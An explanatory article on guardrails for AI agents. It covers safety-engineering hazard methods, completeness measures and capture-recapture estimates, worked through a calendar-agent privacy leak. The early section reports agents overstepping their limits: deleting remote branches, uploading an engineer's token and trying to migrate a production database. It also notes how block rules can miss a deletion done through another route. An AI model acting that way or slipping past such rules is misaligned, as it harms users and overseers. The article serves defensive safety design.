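# How complete are hand-written lists of unsafe actions for AI agents?

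## Lists of unsafe actions and the methods that produce them

An AI agent is a system in which a language model works through a task in steps, using tools such as email, files or a database. The model itself only produces text. To use a tool, it writes a tool call, which is a structured request with the tool's name and inputs. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which chooses the next step. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, states that the model "never runs anything on its own".

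Other software can therefore always step in between the request and its execution. A guardrail is a check outside or around the model that allows the action, blocks it or passes it to a person. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) tests a common design in which the guardrail compares each proposed call with policies that someone wrote beforehand. If the call breaks a policy, the guardrail blocks it and the agent has to revise its plan.

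Developers write lists of unsafe actions because people who are asked to approve every action see too many requests and stop reading them. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accept 93% of permission prompts, according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Some entries on these lists are simple patterns. The Claude Code rule `Bash(rm *)`, for example, blocks shell commands that start with `rm`, the Unix command for deleting files. Anthropic notes that the program enforces such rules whatever the model tries to do. Other lists use broader categories. In *NEXUS*, Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026) wrote nine rules for a monitor that inspects an agent's whole plan before any tool runs. The rules cover irreversible actions, access to sensitive data, outbound network traffic, budget limits and actions triggered by untrusted input, among other things. *Toward Safe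 LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that checking each rule takes milliseconds. It rates runtime monitoring as the most practical approach so far, although its guarantees cover only one step or a few steps ahead.

Some entries in lists of unsafe actions come from accidents. Anthropic keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehaviour, in which one agent deleted remote code branches after misreading an instruction, another uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster, and another tried to migrate a live production database. To stop cases like these, the company designed auto mode, which replaces most permission prompts with a second model that judges each risky action. Auto mode comes with more than twenty block rules in four groups: destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting things the agent has no reason to trust, and bypassing review or interfering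 with other people's work. It also suspends user permissions that would let an agent run arbitrary code, and Anthropic writes of its list of these permissions that "any list will inevitably be incomplete".

A log of incidents records only what has already gone wrong. The other way to compile a list is to analyze in advance what could go wrong, using methods that engineers developed for weapons, chemical plants and aircraft.

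### From a calendar to a set of rules

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows how such an analysis could work on a very small agent, which resolves scheduling conflicts whenever the user edits a calendar. The agent has three tools: `list_events` returns all events with their details, `update_event` changes an event, and `send_email` sends a message to an address. The paper uses a narrow agent because precise safety requirements are difficult to state for a general-purpose one, and it argues that a narrow agent is more feasible to secure.

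In their example, the user's calendar contains an appointment for the treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a work meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting, the user agrees, and the agent emails the people concerned, disclosing the medical appointment to colleagues. The harm comes from information about the appointment passing from the calendar into the email, with no attacker involved and no tool malfunctioning. Reading the calendar, moving a meeting and writing to its participants are all part of the agent's job. A second language model could screen outgoing mail for sensitive content, but someone would have to foresee the problem first, and the screening model might still miss what the appointment's title implies or block harmless messages.

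Doshi and colleagues start with the people the agent affects. The user is a direct stakeholder, and the other participants in an event are indirect ones. The analyst writes down what each stakeholder values and treats a failure to protect it as a loss. For example, the user values privacy, so a leak of private information is a loss, as is late news of a change for participants who value timely communication. Next, the analyst looks for system behaviour that could cause each loss, such as including private information in an email. The analyst then judges which losses matter enough to address, and can deliberately remove items from the list at this step.

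This produces two requirements. The first is that notification emails include only the essential details of the event (time, location, title, description) and leave out private information, such as personal reasons for the change, unless the user explicitly authorises sharing it. The second is that the agent must promptly notify all other participants whenever it updates an event.

A model may read such sentences in more than one way, and software cannot verify them, so the paper turns each into a specification that a program can enforce. The first specification constrains the flow of information. All details of an event are private from anyone who does not attend it, anything derived from private information is at least as private, and each `send_email` call must exclude data that is private from the recipient. Bob does not attend the medical appointment, so its title and any phrase the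 agent derives from it are private from him, and the guardrail refuses the email without anyone judging whether the title is embarrassing. The second specification constrains order by requiring one `send_email` to every participant directly after each `update_event`.

The guardrail can enforce the first specification only if it can identify which data are private. This is hard because everything a tool returns enters the model's context and can influence anything the model writes afterwards. Doshi and colleagues propose that tools carry mandatory labels for what they can do, how confidential their data are and how far to trust their output. They would add these labels to the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

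The specifications then feed four tiers of enforcement, which apply to flows of data and to sequences of tool calls alike.

| Tier | What the guardrail does | Example for the calendar agent |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Denies the flow automatically | Private data may not enter `send_email` |
| Mustlist | Requires the flow | One `send_email` per participant after each `update_event` |
| Allowlist | Permits the flow without asking the user | The first confirmation email to each participant after an update |
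| Confirmation | Asks the user to decide | Whether an email may include private information |

Developers can set the tiers more or less strictly. A cautious developer might forbid any `send_email` after `list_events`. Another might strip unrelated events from the model's context before it drafts the message, or allow emails that follow an approved template. Whatever the setting, the check has to run outside the agent and intercept every call. The paper tests the logic in a formal model, but leaves building a working policy engine and measuring how many risky interactions the process covers to future work.

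### Four methods for finding hazards

STPA, the procedure that Doshi and colleagues adapted, is the newest of four methods that recur in the evidence on completeness. All four are used to identify and list the hazards and accidents associated with a system, which is how the UK Ministry of Defence's *SMP05. Hazard Identification and Analysis* (2021) defines the task. They differ in where the analyst starts.

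In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst takes each component or process step in turn and asks how it can fail, what might cause the failure, what the effects would be, how serious they are, how anyone would notice and which safeguards exist. The method goes back to a United States military procedure of 1949. The answers go into a table with one row per failure. In one row for a ship's ballast system, from the UK Ministry of Defence's *FMEA/FMECA* guidance, a blocked water inlet keeps the tanks from filling and the ship loses stability. The same guidance warns that analysts who take failures one at a time may overlook important combinations, and that the method does not fit human factors easily. It is also hard to apply to software because, as Teikari (2014) points out in *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems*, nobody has a catalogue of the ways a program can fail.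 An analyst who went through the calendar agent tool by tool could miss the leak, since every tool worked.

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) starts from what the designers intended. The British chemical company ICI devised it in the early 1960s after finding that the quality of its earlier safety reviews depended too heavily on who was on the team, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *HAZOP* guidance. A group of about five to eight people, led by an experienced chair, goes through a plant line by line, combining guide words such as "no", "more" or "reverse" with parameters such as flow or pressure. Each combination is a deviation to discuss. For a tanker refuelling a ship at sea, "reverse" plus "flow" leads the team to consider fuel siphoning back as a sailor disconnects the hose, identify the risk of a spill and fire, and recommend a non-return valve. The team logs deviations,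 causes, consequences, safeguards and actions. For the calendar agent, applying "as well as" to the content of an email leads the team to the leak, provided that someone thinks of a medical appointment.

The structured what-if technique (SWIFT) is similar to HAZOP but faster, and it looks at whole systems or subsystems. A team of four to eight brainstorms "what if" questions in categories such as operating errors, utility failures and emergency operations. The leader brings in a checklist only when ideas run out, so that the team doesn't rely on it. The team logs each question with its consequences, existing safeguards and recommendations. Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, ran a SWIFT workshop for a clinic that monitors patients on blood thinners, where the facilitators first asked what would happen if staff did not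 obtain the patient list. The workshop took two hours, compared with six for a healthcare version of FMEA. The drawback of this faster method, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *SWIFT* guidance, is that the analysis depends entirely on what the participants know and think to ask.

In the handbook for system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), Leveson and Thomas (2018) have the analyst start by naming the losses that stakeholders will not accept, then the hazards that could lead to them, and then the constraints that would prevent the hazards. Most of these constraints restate a hazard as something that must not happen. The analyst next draws a control structure, a diagram of who gives commands to whom and what feedback comes back, and examines every command for ways it could be unsafe. The final step is to look for scenarios that explain why an unsafe command might occur. Because the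 method does not assume that anything has broken, it suits software, and researchers have begun to apply it to advanced AI, for example in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026). *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) studies an AI tool that itself performs hazard analysis, and the hazards include emailing a report with unresolved errors.

Leveson and Thomas distinguish four types of unsafe control action, which analysts usually set out as a grid with a row for each command. For the calendar agent they could look like this:

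- The controller does not give the command. The agent moves the meeting and sends no email, and Bob turns up at noon.
- The controller gives the command in a context where it is unsafe. The agent sends an email that contains details private to the recipient.
- The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order. The email about the new time reaches Bob after the old one has passed.
- The command stops too soon or lasts too long. This type needs an action with a duration, which none of the three calendar tools has; the handbook's example is an aircraft's automatic brake that releases before the plane has slowed to taxiing speed.

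### Hazard, action and rule

Hazards, unsafe actions and rules are different things, though they are easy to confuse in a short example with one of each. A hazard is a state or event that can lead to a loss, such as a colleague being able to read about someone else's private appointment. An unsafe action is something the agent does, or fails to do, that leads to the hazard in a particular context. Sending email, for example, is unsafe only in some contexts. Leveson and Thomas insist on including the context because engineers would never build in a command that was always dangerous. A rule is a sentence or a piece of code that forbids or requires certain actions.

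The number of unsafe actions rarely matches the number of hazards. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to keep system-level hazards to about seven to ten, yet their partial table for one aircraft braking command contains six unsafe control actions. The calendar agent also has more than one route to its hazard. It could use `update_event` to write the reason for the change into the meeting's description on a shared calendar, where Bob would read it. Doshi and colleagues wrote the enforceable part of their first specification only for `send_email`, so this action would produce the same hazard without breaking the rule. An analyst can thus list the right hazard but miss an action that leads to it, or list the right action but write a rule that is too narrow.

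Rules can also be too broad. The cautious policy of forbidding `send_email` after `list_events` prevents the leak. But the agent has to read the calendar to find a conflict, so the policy also blocks the notices that the second specification requires, and the participants suffer the other loss on the analyst's list. The rule `Bash(rm *)` is both too broad and too narrow, because it blocks the deletion of a worthless temporary file but does not match a Python script that deletes a valuable one.

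The New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011), which cover one of the older methods, state that the guide words ensure questions that "explore every conceivable way in which operation could deviate from the design intention". Two pages later, however, they state that a study's effectiveness depends on the team's skills and insights, among other things. The UK Ministry of Defence tells its project teams that no single approach is likely to be sufficient.

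The ministry's teaching material gives a small hint of why. Its HAZOP and SWIFT pages both analyse the same fuel transfer at sea, with the same tank sizes, pressure and flow rate, and each sample log lists five causes of trouble. The HAZOP log has two closed valves, a blockage, the siphoning and a ruptured hose or pipe. The SWIFT log has heavy seas, a connection to the wrong tank, a pump that cracks in the cold, an emergency manoeuvre and a ruptured hose. Only the rupture is in both. The logs are extracts that show trainees how to fill in a form, so they don't measure how complete either method is, and Potts and colleagues found in 2014 that there was little evidence on the reliability or validity of such methods. But the logs do raise the question of how much a careful team leaves out even after working through its whole method, and any list of forbidden actions depends on the answer.

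## What "complete" means and how it is measured

A complete hazard list would contain every hazard of the system, but nobody has the true list to compare an analyst's list with. Ladkin (2005), in *Ontological Analysis*, asks whether analysts have thought of everything and, if so, how they know. Ladkin holds that analysts cannot answer these questions using common methods such as HAZOP and FMEA.

In Ladkin's own approach, completeness is relative to a description of the system. The analyst starts with a description simple enough to be almost obviously correct, lists its objects, their properties and their relations, and works through the accidents that those terms can express. The analyst then adds detail in small steps and proves that each version correctly refines the one before. Ladkin took the idea from a project on a mobile-phone protocol. His group began with a plain queue, which messages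 join at one end and leave at the other, and reached the working algorithm after about a hundred pages of proofs.

This narrows the question to the first description, which is small enough to inspect, but the analyst still has to choose its terms. If a description of the calendar agent has terms for events, addresses and emails but none for who may know what, an analyst could work through all of it and still miss the leak of the medical appointment. Taylor (1981), in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, asks that analysts know which types of hazard they have found and which they have not investigated. That would at least show readers the gaps the analyst has thought of.

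### Three ratios and what they leave out

The alternative is to compare the list with some substitute for the true one. Suokas, in *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, a Finnish dissertation of 1985, used three substitutes to evaluate HAZOP and a second method called work safety analysis: the lists of other analysts who studied the same object in parallel, the results of other methods, and actual accidents. Each gives a ratio, which Caseley, Guerra and Froome, in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, restate as formulas:

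- Reliability = hazards that one person or team found ÷ all hazards that anyone found in the experiment
- Coverage = hazards that the method found ÷ all hazards that anyone found in the experiment and that lie within the method's search pattern
- Validity = hazards in accident reports that the method had found ÷ all hazards in accident reports

Reliability is the easiest measure to obtain because it needs only a second team. Suppose three analysts study the calendar agent and list 20 different hazards between them, 12 of which are on Anna's list. Her reliability is 60%. If a fourth analyst adds four new hazards, her reliability falls to 50%, although her list has not changed. A hazard that all four overlook does not affect the ratio. High reliability therefore shows that analysts find the same hazards, but they could still all be missing others.

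Coverage is useful for judging whether a method finds the hazards it is designed to find. FMEA looks for failing tools, so it would be unfair to blame it for missing a leak in which every tool worked. If 8 of the 20 hazards involve a failing tool and FMEA finds 7 of them, its coverage is 88%. But a developer who turns that FMEA into rules has rules for only 7 of the 20 hazards, and the agent's users are exposed to all 20. Coverage also depends on which hazards are judged to fall within the method's search pattern, and a narrow reading raises the score.

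Validity comes closest to what a developer wants to know, because its denominator consists of things that went wrong. But accident data usually arrive late in a system's life, and Caseley and colleagues point out that even after a system is retired, its accidents may not have revealed every hazard. Accident data can also make the original analysis look worse than it was, because a hazard that analysts list and engineers then prevent causes no accident and drops out of the ratio, while an overlooked hazard stays in. One way to avoid this bias is to take incidents from elsewhere and judge whether a method would have identified their causes, as *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions* (Suokas and Pyy, 1988) did for process plants.

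The ratios can differ a good deal for the same method. Caseley and colleagues cite Suokas's figures for HAZOP as 89% coverage and 71% validity. Entries that are not real hazards do not lower any of the three ratios, so a team can raise its score by writing down everything it can think of. In a list of rules, each needless entry would block useful work.

Suokas later proposed the three ratios as general measures of quality in *Evaluation of the quality of safety and risk analysis* (1988), arguing that people often criticised safety analyses as incomplete with little scientific evidence either way. Almost two decades later, Caseley and colleagues found no further published evidence that industry had used the ratios.

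### Deciding whether two entries are the same hazard

Before calculating any of these ratios, someone has to decide which entries on different lists refer to the same hazard. Caseley and colleagues had to do this for two contractors competing for a British defence contract. Independent safety auditors compared the contractors' hazard logs, and their comparisons fell into four classes.

| Class of match | Contractor 1 | Contractor 2 |
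|---|---|---|
| 1. Equivalent wording and meaning | Inadvertent operation of a certain function | The same function inadvertently activated |
| 2. Different wording, same intent | Exposure to excessive noise | High audible noise level |
| 3. One entry against several, or several against several | Stressful working environment; inadequate training; inadequate electronic manuals | Human error |
| 4. No match | Exposure to excessive vibration | No equivalent |
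| 4. No match | No equivalent | Inadequate ventilation |

The auditors treated the two entries about noise as a match, which hides a difference between them. "Exposure" refers only to the people operating the equipment, while Contractor 2's entry about a high noise level also covers the danger that noise could give away a friendly position to the enemy.

Contractor 2's entry "human error" was harder to count because it covered three of Contractor 1's entries. If the auditor counts one match, Contractor 1 loses credit for separating three problems that call for different remedies. If the auditor counts three, Contractor 2 gets credit for three hazards from a two-word entry. Vague entries have this advantage in any comparison. "The agent does something harmful" would match every specific entry on another team's list, but no developer could turn it into a rule.

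Even careful people can disagree about whether two entries match. When Potts and colleagues compared their two lists for the blood-thinner clinic, two of them first judged the matches independently. Their kappa was 0.48, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Both had found entries that overlapped only partly, such as overlooking a patient's special requirements and overlooking a patient's need for transport. They added a category for partial matches and discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus.

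Researchers who test software usability face the same problem, because their evaluators also write free-text lists of what they find. In *Comparison of techniques for matching of usability problem descriptions*, Hornbæk and Frøkjær (2008) had 52 novice evaluators match the same set of problem descriptions using one of four techniques. The techniques produced different numbers of groups and grouped different problems together. In another experiment, the two researchers had 50 novices match problems alone and then in teams, while ten experts matched the same problems independently. Overall agreement between evaluators was similar whoever did the matching, but individuals, teams and experts fundamentally disagreed about which problems were the same. Hornbæk and Frøkjær suggest dropping the assumption that a correct matching exists.

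One of the four techniques matched problems by the similarity of their solutions. This has some appeal for lists of forbidden actions, where two entries would count as one if a single rule prevented both. But it would give odd results for the calendar agent. The `send_email` rule stops the leak by email but not the same leak through a meeting description, so comparing rules would show a gap where comparing hazards would show a match.

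### Four percentages from one pair of lists

Two hospital teams applied FMEA to the same process, and each listed 50 hazards, 17 of which were on both lists. Together the lists had 100 entries but only 83 distinct hazards. Even when it is settled which entries match, the level of agreement depends on which number the 17 shared hazards are divided by.

| Measure | Calculation | Result | If the lists were identical | If they had nothing in common |
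|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared hazards ÷ all entries | 17 ÷ 100 | 17% | 50% | 0% |
| Shared hazards ÷ distinct hazards | 17 ÷ 83 | 20% | 100% | 0% |
| Shared hazards ÷ length of either list | 17 ÷ 50 | 34% | 100% | 0% |
| Suokas's reliability: one list ÷ distinct hazards | 50 ÷ 83 | 60% | 100% | 50% |

A critic of FMEA could correctly report 17% and a defender 60% from the same results. The 17% figure is hard to defend as a measure of agreement because perfect agreement would score only 50%. Suokas's reliability has the opposite fault. With two teams and lists of equal length, it cannot fall below 50%, even if the teams have no hazards in common.

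The 20% figure is what usability researchers call any-two agreement. Lewis and Sauro's *Assessing Interrater Reliability in UX Research* gives the example of two evaluators who found 14 and 17 problems. They shared 10 of the 21 distinct problems, for an agreement of 48%. With more than two evaluators, any-two agreement is the average over all pairs.

The 34% figure has a less obvious justification, which comes from kappa. To correct for chance, kappa needs the number of items that both judges rejected, and a hazard list does not contain the hazards that neither team thought of. Carpentier, Combescure and colleagues (2017), in *Kappa statistic to measure agreement beyond chance in free-response assessments*, solved this for radiologists, who report the lesions they see and not the healthy tissue. Let *d* be the number of shared findings, *b* and *c* the numbers that only one judge reported,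 and *a* the unknown number of possible findings that neither reported. Then

kappa = 2(*ad* − *bc*) ÷ [(*b* + *c*)(*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*) + 2(*ad* − *bc*)]

As *a* grows, the terms that don't contain *a* become negligible, and kappa approaches 2*d* ÷ (*b* + *c* + 2*d*). For the two lists of 50, *b* and *c* are each 33 and *d* is 17, so this limit is 34 ÷ 100, or 34%. We can therefore read the 34% as agreement beyond chance, as long as the possible hazards vastly outnumber those on the lists.

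Setting *a* to zero instead would badly understate agreement. Carpentier and colleagues analysed scans of 84 children, in which two radiologists agreed on 173 of 249 lesions. The formula above gives 0.82, while ordinary kappa with *a* at zero gives −0.13, which would mean that the radiologists agreed less often than expected by chance.

The same scans show how much coarse categories inflate measured agreement. When the researchers asked only whether each radiologist had found anything in a given child, kappa rose to 0.92, because two radiologists who saw different lesions in one child now counted as agreeing. The same problem can arise with an STPA table. The calendar agent has three commands and there are four types of unsafe control action, so one could ask two analysts which of the twelve cells contain a danger and calculate an ordinary kappa. Two analysts who each put an entry under "`send_email`,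 unsafe in this context" would then agree, even if one was thinking of the medical appointment and the other of an email to the wrong address.

### Estimating what both teams missed

None of these percentages directly includes hazards that neither team listed. Capture-recapture, a method from biology, is an attempt to count them. To estimate how many fish live in a lake, a biologist catches some, marks them and puts them back. If half of the next catch is marked, the first catch was probably about half of all the fish.

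For hazards, the first team's list takes the place of the marked fish and the second team's list is the next catch. Call the lengths of the lists N1 and N2, the number of shared hazards N12 and the unknown total N. If the second list is a fair sample of all hazards, the first team's share of that list should equal its share of the total:

N12 ÷ N2 = N1 ÷ N, and therefore N = N1 × N2 ÷ N12

Caseley and colleagues give an example in which one team finds 20 hazards, the other finds 30, and 15 are common to both. The first team found half of the second team's hazards, so its 20 should be half of all the hazards, which puts the total at 40. The two lists contain 35 distinct hazards, which leaves 5 that both teams missed. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) calculates the number missed directly by multiplying the number only the first team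 found (5) by the number only the second team found (15), then dividing by the number both found (15).

For the two lists of 50 with 17 items in common, the estimated total is 147, including 64 that neither team found. Each team therefore found an estimated 50 ÷ 147, or 34%, of the total. This matches the figure in the table above, so under the assumptions of capture-recapture, the share of one list that appears on the other also estimates how complete each list is. Caseley and colleagues suggest using such an estimate to forecast validity long before there are any accidents to count.

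The formula behaves badly when lists are short, and it fails altogether when they have nothing in common, because it then divides by zero. A version by the statistician Douglas Chapman reduces the error for small samples:

N = (N1 + 1)(N2 + 1) ÷ (N12 + 1) − 1

For lists of 20 and 30 items with 15 in common, Chapman's formula gives an estimated total of 39.7, close to the original formula's 40. The gap is wider for short lists. The Ministry of Defence's two sample fuel-transfer logs have five causes each and one in common, so the original formula gives 25 causes and Chapman's gives 17. One more match would lower these estimates to 12.5 and 11.

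*Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* lists the conditions for using capture-recapture with two sources: the sources are independent, the matching is adequate, every case has the same chance of appearing in a source, and the population is closed. The French study could assume a closed population because it counted people who had died, and they could not leave the population.

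Hazards belong to a closed population only if both teams analyse the same fixed system. The two defence contractors had designed different products, and Caseley and colleagues attribute some of the mismatches between the contractors' logs to differences in design. A hazard that exists in only one design cannot be on both lists, so it raises the estimated total even though nobody overlooked it. The estimate also rises if a developer gives the calendar agent a fourth tool between the two analyses. *Estimating the size of the homeless adolescent population*, a study of seven Cambodian cities, warns that children entering or leaving the area during a two-day count could inflate the estimate in the same way.

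Two teams are independent if one team finding a hazard does not change the chance that the other finds it. Teams that talk to each other are not independent, and teams that never meet may not be either if they work from the same checklist or the same record of past incidents. They find the same hazards more often than independent teams would, and the extra overlap lowers the estimate. According to *On the estimation of population size* (2017), this often happens in public health and demography. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* gives an example from France, where the doctors who code a diagnosis in the hospital database often also report the case to other registers. The same review notes that testing whether two sources are dependent always requires at least a third. Two hazard lists alone therefore cannot show whether the teams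 were statistically independent.

### Hazards that are hard to find

The least plausible condition is that every hazard is equally easy to discover. Suppose two equally skilled teams, working without contact, search a system with 100 hazards. Half of the hazards are fairly obvious, and each team finds any given one with probability 0.65. The other half are obscure, and the probability is 0.05.

Each team can expect to find 32.5 obvious hazards and 2.5 obscure ones, 35 in all. Both teams find a given obvious hazard with probability 0.65 × 0.65, so the expected overlap is 21.125 obvious hazards plus only 0.125 obscure ones, or 21.25. The estimated total is then 35 × 35 ÷ 21.25, or about 58 hazards, while the true total is 100.

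The error is worse for the number of hazards still to be found. Together the teams have found about 49 distinct hazards, so the estimate suggests that about 9 remain, but 51 remain, and 45 of those are obscure. Each team has found 35% of the hazards but appears to have found 61%.

When two equally skilled teams work independently, the expected counts give an estimate of N ÷ (1 + *v*²), where N is the true number of hazards and *v* is the standard deviation of the discovery probabilities divided by their average. In the example, *v* is 0.86. The estimate is too low unless all hazards are equally easy to find, in which case *v* is zero.

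Assuming that some hazards are hard to find is not enough to correct the estimate either. Suppose that the 50 obvious hazards come with 500 very obscure ones, each of which a team finds with probability 0.005. Each team again expects 35 finds, with about 21.1 in common, and the estimate is again 58. The two lists look the same as before, but the true total is now 550. *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples* (Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier, 2016) cites earlier work suggesting that nobody can estimate a total reliably under such conditions. It proposes estimating only the number of members whose chance of discovery exceeds some threshold. For a hazard list, that would be the number of hazards that teams like these have a reasonable chance of finding, which is useful but leaves out the hazards that worry people most.

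Unequal difficulty can also push the estimate up, if what is easy for one team is hard for the other. If each team finds one half of the 100 hazards with probability 0.65 and the other half with probability 0.05, with the halves reversed between the teams, each still expects 35 finds, but the expected overlap drops to 3.25 and the estimate rises to 377. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) warns that assuming equal chances can bias the result in arbitrary ways. Two teams using the same method are probably closer to the first case, since the method directs them to the same places, while teams using methods that start from different questions may be closer to the second.

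Caseley and colleagues give a simple example in which the numbers alone cannot show whether a list is complete. One team finds 30 hazards and another finds 20, all of which are on the first team's list. The estimated total is 30, so the first team seems to have found everything. That may be true, or the second team may have done a cursory search and found only the easy hazards.

Software engineers can check such estimates by having people inspect documents whose defects others have already counted. Briand, El Emam and colleagues, in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, used inspections of eight requirements documents by software professionals at NASA. The median estimates were consistently too low, and with fewer than four inspectors none of the statistical models was accurate enough. With at least four, the models that allow for some defects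 being harder to find than others had a median error of 5% to 16%. For some documents, the "true" count was itself approximated by the defects found in later stages of development. Any defect that was never found would make the underestimate larger.

El-Emam and Laitenberger ran computer simulations in which the true number of defects was known. Each simulated document had 30 defects and two inspectors. With two capable inspectors and only easy defects, the median error of Chapman's formula was zero. When 10 of the 30 defects were very hard to find, its estimate was typically 27% too low, and when 20 were, it was typically 53% too low.

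They still recommend Chapman's formula for deciding whether to inspect a document again, because a wrong estimate can lead to the right decision. Suppose an organisation requires inspectors to find at least 57% of defects, and they find 20 out of 30. If the formula estimates 24 defects in total, it is 20% too low, but the document passes whether the inspectors' share is the true 67% or the estimated 83%. The decision is wrong when the true and estimated shares fall on opposite sides of the threshold. In the example with 100 hazards, the two teams together found 49%, which should trigger another analysis, but the estimate puts their share at 85%, which would not.

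Many of the more elaborate models use additional information about each case. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) reviews several that allow for unequal chances and dependent lists, and applies one to deaths in the Gaza conflict. Records of people come with details such as age and place, but hazard analysts would first have to work out which features make a hazard hard to notice, usually from only a few dozen entries.

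Matching errors also distort the estimate. If the auditor in the example with 20, 30 and 15 overlooks three matches because the teams used different words, the overlap falls to 12 and the estimate rises from 40 to 50. Overlooked matches make lists look less complete than they are, while overly generous matching, such as pairing "human error" with everything, makes them look more complete. In the system with 100 hazards, an auditor who missed 9 of the 21 shared finds would get almost exactly the right total by accident.

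Statisticians can correct for overlooked matches between records of people. *Naive linkage error corrected dual system estimation* (Račinskij, 2020) proposes one such correction and discusses how large a sample to match again as a check. Two census records either belong to the same person or they do not, but Hornbæk and Frøkjær doubt that there is any correct way to match usability problems. If the same is true of hazards, matching a sample again would show how much two auditors differ, but not which of them is right.

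## Agreement between analysts who use the same method

The two lists of 50 hazards in the calculations above come from a hospital trust in London. Shebl (2010), in *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, had two teams apply FMEA in parallel to the same process, the use of vancomycin and gentamicin. These intravenous antibiotics can damage a patient's kidneys or hearing if the dose is too high, so staff measure how much of the drug is in the patient's blood and adjust the dose.

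Each team had seven members, including at least one senior doctor, one pharmacist and one nurse, and met four times for 90 minutes. Shebl tried to keep everything except the people the same. Both teams worked under the same hospital policies and ground rules, began and ended at the same steps, and excluded the same groups of patients. The same two facilitators ran the meetings and kept out of the discussion.

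The teams drew similar maps of the process, one with 8 main steps and 23 smaller ones, the other with 10 and 29. Their lists of failures were much less alike. Each team listed 50, and only 17 appeared on both lists. Chapman's formula gives an estimate of 144 possible failures in total, close to the 147 calculated above.

Some of the gap came from differences in team membership. One team included a laboratory manager and treated laboratory analysis as a separate step, while the other had four pharmacists and included two pharmacy reviews in its map. Shebl assigned volunteers to teams according to when they could attend, and names the difficulty of matching the teams' experience as the main limitation of both the study and FMEA in practice. If a hospital runs only one FMEA, its list depends on who was available to take part.

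The ground rules probably affected the result too, because they asked members to list failures they had encountered in their daily work. The experiment therefore compares what two groups of seven people had seen more than what they could imagine. It also had only two teams, and a third might have agreed with either of them more or less than they agreed with each other.

### Two contractors over the course of a project

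A team with six hours of meetings may run out of time. Caseley and colleagues compared the hazard logs of two defence contractors that had far more time. The contractors were competing to supply equipment for a land vehicle, and worked from the same user requirement under the same safety standard. Both used HAZOP, checklists and their experience of similar projects. Their safety engineers spent 344 and 350 hours on a preliminary hazard list and two related tasks.

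One independent auditor compared the logs halfway through the assessment phase, when the contractors were working out their designs. Another auditor, who had not seen the first comparison, compared them again at the end. Agreement in the table is the number of shared hazards divided by the average length of the two lists, which is 34% for the hospital teams.

| Stage | Contractor 1 | Contractor 2 | Shared | Distinct hazards | Agreement | Estimated total |
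|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway, with optional enhancements | 46 | 40 | 22 | 64 | 51% | 83.6 |
| Halfway, without them | 45 | 33 | 22 | 56 | 56% | 67.5 |
| End | 40 | 41 | 35 | 46 | 86% | 46.9 |

The enhancements were extra features that the project considered and later abandoned. They added one hazard to Contractor 1's log and seven to Contractor 2's, and none of the eight matched. Perhaps Contractor 2 had done more work on them. A developer who gives an agent a new tool is in a similar position, because people have only begun to analyse the tool.

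By the end, the two logs agreed well. The estimated number of hazards that both contractors missed is less than one, although this estimate would be too low if some hazards were hard for both of them to find. Caseley and colleagues suggest that agreement may have risen because the hazard identification process had matured.

The number of distinct hazards fell from 56 to 46, so at least ten entries disappeared. That would not have happened if each contractor had only added hazards the other already had. Contractor 1 had 23 hazards that were not on the other log halfway through, and 5 by the end. The contractors may have merged or reworded some entries and dropped others along with parts of a design, but the totals do not show how many.

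The change of auditor could also have raised agreement if the second auditor matched entries more generously. But it cannot explain the whole rise, because agreement would have been only 85% even if the first auditor had matched all 33 of Contractor 2's hazards. Customer feedback does not explain the rise either, because the ministry told the winning contractor about possible omissions only at the end of the phase.

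Design differences explain part of the early gap, but probably not most of it. Caseley and colleagues do not say how many mismatches they attribute to design. They argue that when the user requirement is the same, a different design is more likely to change a hazard's severity or how to control it than whether analysts identify it. The final count supports this, because the designs still differed at the end, but only 11 hazards were then on just one log, compared with 34 halfway through. Unless the designs had become much more alike by then, their differences can explain at most about a third of the early mismatches. Two of the hazards that only one contractor listed, excessive vibration and inadequate ventilation, do not sound specific to one design, and Caseley and colleagues describe them as apparently obvious.

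So two experienced teams with hundreds of hours can agree much better than the hospital teams did. But they reached that agreement only at the end of the phase. Anyone who had written rules from one contractor's log at the halfway point would have been working from an estimated half to two-thirds of the hazards.

### Agreement on hazards, causes and remedies

Analysts can agree on what might go wrong and still disagree on how it would happen. In the parallel analyses described above, Suokas compared three kinds of entry: hazards, deviations (events that could lead to an accident) and determining factors (permanent weaknesses in safety). According to Caseley and colleagues' summary, reliability for hazards reached 100% in only one of three HAZOP studies. Reliability fell to as low as 50% when Suokas included deviations and determining factors.

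For the calendar agent, the hazard might be that a colleague learns about someone's medical appointment. A deviation would be an email that quotes the event's title, and a determining factor would be a calendar tool that does not label private events. Two analysts could both list the hazard while only one thinks of the email that quotes the title. A guardrail has to check something specific, so its rules depend on the detailed entries, where Suokas found less agreement.

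The 50% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many analysts there were. It is the lowest possible score for two equally long lists, but with five analysts it would mean considerable overlap.

Suokas attributed many of the omissions to the two methods' search procedures, which "resemble a heuristic rather than an algorithmic procedure". A guide word directs analysts to a place in the system, but which hazards they find depends on what occurs to them. Experience did not reliably make up for this, and in one case the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards. Suokas proposed better search procedures, more training and computerised expert systems.

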